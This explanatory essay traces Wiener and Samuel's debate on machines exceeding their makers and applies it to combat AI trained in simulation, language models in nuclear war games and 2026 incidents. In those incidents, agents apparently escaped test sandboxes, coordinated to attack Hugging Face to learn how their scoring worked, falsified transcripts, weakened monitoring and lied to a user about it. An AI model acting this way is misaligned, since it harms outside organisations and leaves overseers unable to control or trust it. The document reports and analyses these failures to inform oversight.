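Turing's better point was that people wrongly assume that a mind which knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Suppose a student writes a short program to find the ten-thousandth prime number. The answer, 104,729, follows entirely from the definition of a prime and her instructions, but she does not know it before she runs the program. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it, though the teacher could still predict some of its behaviour.

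Samuel's slogan is therefore true if it means that everything a program does results from its instructions and its data, but Wiener never denied that. Samuel refuted the other reading, that programmers know in advance what their program will do, when he wrote in his own paper that the correct weights were unknown when learning began.

Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory human will leaves out the possibility that a programmer doesn't foresee what a program will do. In his early experiments, the learning process began to swing back and forth. He had not intended this, and neither magic nor a will was needed to produce it. It happened because the program was comparing scores it had calculated with different sets of weights. Samuel likened the swings to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback circuit.

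In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, recalled how often people at computing conferences had claimed that computers never depart from their programs unless they malfunction. He thought this had been a useful thing to tell beginners, but had become less useful now that computers played checkers and proved theorems. He suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

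Wiener and Samuel were partly arguing about different things, because a machine can exceed its designer in several ways. It may be more skilled than its designer. It may do things the designer did not foresee, or things the designer cannot understand. Or it may escape the designer's authority, so that the designer no longer sets its goals or cannot stop it. A machine can do any one of these without doing the others, and Samuel's reply deals with some better than others.

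### Skill

The main result of Samuel's 1959 paper was that his program could play checkers better than he could. He denied that this made the machine superior in any general way. He told Burck that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This explains how the machine exceeded his skill but doesn't refute that it did.

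Beating Samuel was not much of a test, though, because he was not a checkers expert. The program also had odd gaps in its play. Samuel noted that after 28 games, the version that adjusted its weights still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a double corner. Wiener had noticed the same clumsiness in endgames and attributed it to the program using one strategy for the whole game.

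The program's public reputation rests mostly on one game. In 1961 two editors asked Samuel for his program's best game to print in an anthology on artificial intelligence. He arranged a match against Robert Nealey, a nearly blind player from Connecticut, and in 1962 the program won. IBM's newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose account is reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and never had the tournament results of a master. The IEEE Computer Society's biography *Arthur Lee Samuel* nevertheless describes him as the state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the nation.

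Schaeffer analyzed the game using Chinook, a far stronger checkers program that he and his colleagues later built. Chinook rated the position a draw until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which let the program get a king without giving anything up. The program then made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance.

Nealey won a six-game rematch by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel acknowledged the following year, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program still could not outplay masters. Even so, when Schaeffer asked an official in 1992 why Canada's science funding council had turned down his checkers research, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty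 years earlier.

By the 1960s a program could play checkers better than its designer, but not better than the best players. Mathematics offered similar examples. Good described a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image. The proof was new to the programmers, though Pappus of Alexandria had found it more than 1,500 years earlier. Good thought some of the machine proofs were better than any their programmers would have come up with. According to Burck, another program found a shorter proof of a theorem than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had given in *Principia Mathematica*.

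Herbert Simon, who helped write that second program, forecast in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important new theorem. He still stood by this in 1964. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. None of Deep Blue's designers could have played Kasparov as an equal. Since then nobody has seriously doubted that a machine can outperform its makers at the task they built it for.

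### Foresight and understanding

Samuel did not foresee what his program would learn. His records show that during the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed, which means the program had begun to treat as a weakness something it had earlier treated as a strength.

Samuel also found that a bad opponent could easily mislead the program. When the opponent blundered, Alpha's position improved and its weights got the credit. He revised the rule so that good luck changed the weights less than bad luck did. He made several similar repairs, each after seeing the program go wrong. Samuel had put the original fault in himself without knowing it, so the principle that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" does not protect against such faults.

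Understanding is a harder case, and the checkers program supports Wiener's argument less than he supposed. Samuel could inspect the program because it frequently printed its twelve leading features with their figures, in a list that anyone who knew checkers could read. After 42 games in a later series, the largest weight, four times the next largest, belonged to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. A player might disagree with that weighting but could see what it meant. The tank-recognition program described earlier has millions of weights, and a similar list would not explain it.

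A single move was harder to follow than the weights. By Samuel's timings, the program needed about 9 milliseconds to make a move on its internal board and score the result with 16 features, so in 30 seconds it could examine at most about 3,300 positions. A person who took one minute to check each position would need 55 hours to retrace one move. Samuel made the same point more strongly when he remarked that the machine did in seconds what would take a person years. He meant to show that the machine was doing nothing mysterious, but he also implicitly conceded Wiener's premise that people may understand what a machine has done only long after it has acted.

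The published notes on the Nealey game, which the University of Alberta attributes to Samuel, describe the program's 25th move as a brilliant one that made victory certain. It was actually the mistake that would have let Nealey draw. Samuel misjudged the move even though he knew every rule in the program and had all the time he wanted. As far as Schaeffer knew, nobody had pointed out the error in print in the 35 years before his book.

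Samuel thought people's understanding would keep up with machines because they would need it to build better ones. He told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seemed to take a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than having the intelligence the machine imitates. He thought control of an artificial brain would grow only as fast as people's own understanding. This is close to Wiener's position, except that Samuel was confident the understanding would come. His own program gives some reason for doubt. To write it, he had to understand how to adjust weights, but not which weights were right. He wrote that apparently no one knew enough about checkers to choose an ideal set of features.

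### Authority

Samuel's reply is strongest on the question of human authority over the machine. His program never played an illegal move, its only goal was to win at checkers, and he could always change it. If learning went badly, he could restore an earlier set of weights. He kept this control even though the program beat him in some games. A machine needs a will to rebel, and Samuel was right that his program had not gained one by learning to play better.

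Wiener's main examples, however, do not depend on a machine rebelling. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions. Even if a machine can produce only what people put into it, they can put in a mistake, and a skilful machine will carry it out skilfully. The give-away checkers program would follow its instructions exactly, and any intention it showed would come from the programmer, who had got one sign wrong.

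Samuel met a milder version of this while developing rote learning. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, and the program came to store such positions with winning scores. Samuel's scoring rewarded winning but not winning soon, so when every move led to another winning position, the program did not favor moves that finished the game over moves that wasted time. Several of his early attempts at learning failed because of this. He fixed the problem by lowering a score slightly for each move needed to reach the target position.

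He could do this because he saw the program dawdle, worked out why, and lost only machine time. In checkers he could always start another game. Samuel had authority over the program throughout, and that authority was useful because he could make mistakes as often as he liked while losing little. His reply to Wiener shows that the programmer is the source of what a machine does, but not that the programmer will find his mistake before it does harm.

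Samuel did not change his mind. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper about automatic machinery that Wiener had written in the early 1950s. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he praised the paper as level-headed but accused Wiener of later developing "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

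That was a fair judgement on the idea that computers would soon take over, but it is much weaker evidence against Wiener's warning about machines that act too fast for people to correct. Samuel himself noted that people had mainly used computers to store and process information. In that kind of work, people usually have time to correct mistakes. If a payroll program makes an error, for example, someone usually has a few days to fix it.

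Samuel's drafts are less confident than his finished comments. In one passage he feared that Wiener's obsession would have been "greatly increased" if Wiener had foreseen the latest advances in computer chips. In another he complained that people who shared Wiener's outlook were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet Wiener had also blamed people, writing in the paper Samuel was reviewing that the machine's dangers were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

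## Combat programs trained in simulation

Wiener warned that a machine trained on war games might win by the rules while harming its owners, and researchers can now test that warning. Engineers have trained programs to fight simulated air battles and have let some fly a real fighter. Researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises.

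### How a score can rise while the purpose suffers

Designers train programs on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want, because training requires a numerical score and their actual goal is often hard to measure or takes too long to observe.

Suppose engineers are training a program to fly a fighter that protects transport planes. A transport's safe arrival comes only after a long flight and depends on many things besides the fighter, so the engineers give the program 10 points for each enemy aircraft it shoots down. The program adopts three ways of flying in turn during training, and the engineers test each on ten flights, with one transport per flight.

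| What the fighter does | Enemy aircraft shot down | Points | Transports that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies badly | 2 | 20 | 4 of 10 |
| Stays near the transport and shoots down attackers | 8 | 80 | 9 of 10 |
| Leaves the transport to hunt for enemy aircraft | 15 | 150 | 5 of 10 |

At first, the program's score rises as it gets better at protecting the transports, because a fighter has to be able to shoot down attackers before it can protect anything. Then the program learns to hunt, and its score nearly doubles while four more transports are lost. Engineers who watch only the score see steady improvement, and the early results give them good reason to trust it. A score that is a good measure of performance early in training may therefore become a bad one as the program grows more skilful.

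### The AlphaDogfight trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited eight teams to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, or close-range aerial combat. The final took place in August 2020. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), a program by Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven and then beat an Air Force pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16.

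Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, describes how Heron trained its program. At the first trial in November 2019, the teams' programs had struggled simply to fly. To make its program robust against any opponent, Heron had it fight billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 others with different rewards and ways of controlling the aircraft. Unlike Banger, the programs could not learn during the trials. Heron's earlier versions had flown through the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, so Banger dived towards it in the last fight. He lost, as Heron had already fixed that fault.

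The scoring rule appears in a paper by the Lockheed Martin team that came second, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance $d$ of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

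This comes to 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so a close shot did damage four times as fast.

The simulator's own reward counted only damage to the opponent. A program that has just started training almost never earns any, so Lockheed's team added its own incentives, including a reward for getting behind the opponent and penalties for sitting in the opponent's sights or flying too low. For two of the program's three ways of flying, the team replaced the reward for getting behind the opponent with one for pointing at it. Those two learned to attack from every side, including head on.

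Heron's program also attacked head on. It kept firing as the two aircraft closed and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Training rules forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gun shots from nearly head on. The simulation enforced neither rule, and DARPA's program manager told Aviation Week that both aircraft, Heron's and Banger's, were "violating routinely".

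The 500-foot rule prevents collisions, but it is also useful in war, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. The damage rules that Pope and colleagues describe cover gun hits and flying too low, but not debris. A program trained on them isn't penalized for flying through it, which is a small, harmless instance of what Wiener predicted.

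The head-on attack was less clearly a mistake. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot in real combat, where the training rules would not apply. If nobody is on board and the aircraft is cheap enough to lose, he may well be right. People have to decide how much the aircraft is worth before they can judge whether the tactic serves its purpose. Like the program, Banger had learned from practice fights whose rules differed from those of war, and he thought the program exploited habits he had formed over years of obeying the training rules.

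The 5–0 result is also weak evidence about real combat because the program received the exact position and movement of both aircraft, with no sensor errors, and its main strength was very precise aiming. Experienced pilots could at least look at the simulation and point out what was missing, but as Wiener noted, there are no veterans of nuclear war who could do the same.

Lockheed's team also found that moving a trained program to a different type of graphics chip changed its outputs by about one part in a million. The program acted 50 times per simulated second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Freezing a program's weights is therefore not quite enough to ensure that a fielded weapon behaves like the one its engineers tested.

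### Flights in the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force next tried such programs in the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. The first flights took place in December 2022, and the first dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023 (Defense News, 2024). The 2020 programs had not learned to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The programs flown in the X-62A followed all the training rules, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

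DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights, which used simulated weapons, had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI with a switch that worked independently of it. They never needed the switch during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place.

The safety pilots had little time in the closest passes. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* describes exchanges at 1,200 miles an hour with the other aircraft less than half a mile away. If that was the speed at which the two aircraft approached each other, they would have covered half a mile in

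$$\frac{0.5}{1200} \times 3600 = 1.5 \text{ seconds}$$

The driver in Wiener's example needed this much time just to react. A safety pilot who waited for a clear mistake at that distance would probably have been too late, so he had to recognise trouble earlier. He was otherwise far better placed than most people who will supervise autonomous weapons, because he had only one aircraft to watch and was sitting in it, where he could feel it turn. He never used the switch, which is reassuring, but it also means the dogfights did not test whether he would have used it in time.

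How well the programs fought is also not publicly known. Officials said that the programs "performed well in general" but withheld their record of wins and losses on national security grounds, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His ride showed that he trusted the system, but not that it could win.

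*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A still lacked. The Air Force has since partly addressed the lack of real sensors. In April 2026, a program used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed was reporting on its own product, and flying into position against a target is easier than fighting one. By July, the Air Force had begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with more modified F-16s, according to Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026).

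Engineers have also used the X-62A to test limits that stay in place whatever the pilot does. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights from September 2024 in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break through boundaries enforced by software. The software passed all 14 tests. In Wiener's terms, such a boundary is a constraint, which experience cannot change, so it should hold even if training has rewarded the wrong thing. But an engineer has to be able to write the boundary as a formula, which is harder for "do not attack a soldier who is surrendering" than for "stay above 1,000 feet."

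### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known example of a weapon pursuing the wrong score is a story about a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, quoted by Verdict, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with an operator approving each strike. The drone "got its points" by destroying sites, so when the operator began refusing some strikes, it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it not to kill the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

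The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the Society added a correction to its website. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the correction. Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. According to TWZ, he told the Society that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". But he added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

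The story therefore doesn't show that any drone has done this, or how often one would. As a thought experiment, it can still show what behavior a score would reward. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys, and 100 if it silences the operator and then destroys all ten sites.

Attacking the operator or the tower helps the drone score points only if it may fire when it receives no signal. If every strike needs approval, a drone that kills its operator earns no further points. The incentive in the story thus comes from letting the operator veto strikes (a human on the loop) instead of making the drone wait for permission (a human in the loop). The simulation would also have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could hit, and the drone would have to hit them by chance during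 training and score higher as a result.

The tower is the more useful half of the story because it shows what can happen when trainers penalise one bad way of earning points but leave the incentive for it in place. In the story, the system learned another bad way. Hamilton was right that this is plausible, but the actual cases of trained systems exceeding their testers' limits in pursuit of a score involve AI agents on computer networks in 2026.

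### Language models in nuclear crises

The newest war games come closer to Wiener's example. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

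At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side threatened strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

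The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions deducted nothing for civilian deaths. In some games the side with more territory at a deadline won everything, so a side that was behind on the last turn had nothing to lose by a nuclear strike. In that position, GPT-5.2 reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a nuclear strike and won. In one scenario, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". The rules have the fault Wiener feared, though the process differs slightly from the one he described because the models had not trained on the game.

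The rules do not explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same ones. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in the same scenario. Payne compared the models with the historical record, not with people playing his game, so his results cannot show that people would have been more restrained. He does cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found the models significantly more aggressive.

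One objection is that the models were playing a part. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and a model that writes a convincing reckless premier in a game may give sober advice to a real general. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a fair answer to the claim that the script determined the results, but it does not show that the models would keep those styles outside the game, where they would have different instructions and real intelligence reports. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and the number of games small, and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

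His own results support the objection more than his reply rebuts it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have called it cautious. If its behaviour in one version of a game is such a poor guide to its behaviour in the next, a general staff can learn little from either about the advice it would give in a real crisis.

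## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes a long series of actions, such as running commands on a computer and reading the results, to complete a task. OpenAI realised what its agents had done only a week after the attack ended. The agents were not weapons, but they chose a target and attacked it without human approval, while the people who could have switched them off did not know what the agents were doing.

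### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave agents a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left out several safeguards that it applies to its public products so that it could see the models' full ability.

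The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Around 95% ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

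*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's theory that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. METR gives a slightly different explanation, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to reject a flag that they had not obtained in the intended way.

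The two explanations overlap. METR used software to classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour by their apparent motives. The software tagged 97 as seeking information about the scoring program and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, though METR did not have time to check the tags carefully.

OpenAI's version of the test never ran the check that the agents expected, so they could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed. The attack gained them no points, so it differs from the case Wiener worried about, in which a machine wins on points but acts against its owners' interests.

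As they worked, many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one described it as "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. A few refused to take part. The agents' reasoning contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July (2026) that they may not have considered their work cheating.

Impossible tasks were part of the cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these probably had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that an unsolved task came up there was therefore

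$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times that of any other task.

### How long discovery took

The Hugging Face attack was one of several such incidents in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The first break-in was in April.

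On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including some that involved Australian government websites. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the complaint, which no court has yet tested. Agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

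The complaint also covers an episode on 20 September, when an agent in training allegedly left its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened.

The table applies Wiener's timing condition to each case by asking whether people acted before the harm became unavoidable.

| What agents did | When | Developer found out | Developer told those affected or the public | Did people act in time? |
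|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet during OpenAI's training runs | 26 May | Late May | August | No, although staff saw it six weeks before the July attack |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20–21 July | No, the attack had been over for a week |
| Entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | No, discovery took at least 44 days |
| Broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | No, the break-ins had already happened |
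| Used an outside chatbot during OpenAI's training | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | Only in part, as the run went on for two hours |

Whether OpenAI met the deadline in the Hugging Face case depends on when the trouble started. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, following an earlier repair. They first extracted secret data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, 276 hours after the agents got out, so OpenAI had missed the deadline before anyone began to investigate.

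OpenAI's staff knew of trouble weeks before the attack. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were communicating through an internal service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was two weeks before the attack, when they could still have prevented it.

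OpenAI had a second chance on 5 July, after the agents generated so much activity that the service crashed. Engineers found that someone had taken control of the service. They rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders handling the incident did not realise there was a message board or why it mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

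Until then, OpenAI had time to act and could stop the tests, but what one team had learned in May did not reach the people making the decisions in July.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software, which reads the reasoning that agents write, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. At the time, OpenAI used such software elsewhere but not on these tests. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software after the attack, when it knew what to look for. A timely warning is also not always enough, because staff received one on 27 June and decided to let the run continue.

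Hugging Face reacted faster, detecting the intrusion and cutting off the remaining agents on 13 July, although many had already stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose model had attacked it. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

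Understanding the agents' reasons took much longer. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 750{,}000}{250} = 3.9 \text{ million minutes}$$

to read them, which is about 32 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. METR's account is the best available, but its authors could not check most of it by hand, and they had agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information.

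### Whose failure it was

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions for each task were to use only the intended flaw. Nobody planned for agents with separate tasks to divide up the work or to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, as some did. The incident can therefore look like a case of machines escaping their makers' control.

However, OpenAI's engineers had helped to produce this behaviour. When they reviewed the experimental model's training, they found that cheating had become more common over time and had sometimes been rewarded. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high score.

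The scoring of the July test may have encouraged cheating too. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an October report by Fortune, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that agents received the same failing mark whether they admitted defeat or the test caught them cheating. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and an agent with an impossible task has a chance $p$ of cheating successfully. Honesty scores 0 and cheating scores $p$ on average, so cheating always pays. If the testers deduct $k$ points whenever they catch a cheat, the average score for cheating becomes

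$$p - k(1-p)$$

and honesty is better only if $k$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. For an agent that gets away with cheating one time in ten, a penalty of 0.12 points is enough. One that succeeds nine times in ten needs a penalty of more than 9 points, so a penalty that works for today's models may be too small for more skilful ones.

People also chose which safeguards to leave out. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

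Human error explains only part of what happened. After the badly configured sandbox was repaired on 5 and 6 July, the agents found another way out, through a weakness that OpenAI did not know about. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company judged the incident to be as much a failure of alignment, meaning of the agents' aims, as of security. The agents did things that nobody had foreseen in detail, and they could do so because people had trained them badly and watched them too little.

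OpenAI was responsible for preparing for an escape, even if it could not have guessed the route or target of this attack. Researchers had known for about ten years that trained programs exploit flaws in their scoring, and OpenAI had published an example itself. It also knew that it was giving hacking tasks to capable agents with fewer safeguards than usual.

The staff on call in June made a bad decision, but they may not have known what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. The company seems more responsible for the failure than any individual in it, so there is no responsibility gap as long as the company can be held accountable. California is suing two OpenAI entities, seeking a court order and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each.

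### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had shut down the experimental model. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family. It also paused part of the training of models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run two days later.

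OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the training or test unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is better than the one the on-call staff seem to have followed in June, because staff should now pause when they are unsure. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

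The episode of 20 September was an early test of these changes. If California's account is right, the run was noticed this time, but it lasted four times as long as the 30-minute limit for severe alerts. Whether this alert counted as severe is unclear. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

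Anthropic also halted cybersecurity tests with outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

METR wants developers to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, as The Decoder reported in July. California's complaint gives a good reason for this. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. Most of the incidents were probably less serious than the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI took to discover the ones it has not disclosed.

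OpenAI's new safeguards depend heavily on monitoring, and agents have already interfered with it. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents doing routine programming work weakened the company's internal monitoring. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

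## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had picked up bad habits in training and had hardly anyone watching them, the Patriot did not learn, and a trained crew sat at its console. Programmers had written its rules by hand.

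A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a computer classifies the objects the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless someone stops it, so the crew is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots first fired at ballistic missiles. Those missiles leave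 a crew too little time to work through each step by hand.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, gives the order of events but not the exact time of each.

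A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The Tornado's flight path fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded radio signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. At 2:48 a.m. their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both airmen instantly.

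By this account, people decided to fire, and their rules of engagement allowed it. The board thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But a crew that waits when a real missile is coming may be killed.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes a descent much steeper than a normal landing, with impact apparently seconds away. The board, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. The board's account of how the aircraft flew is probably more reliable, but the Alliance may be right about how the descent looked on the console.

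### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without firing.

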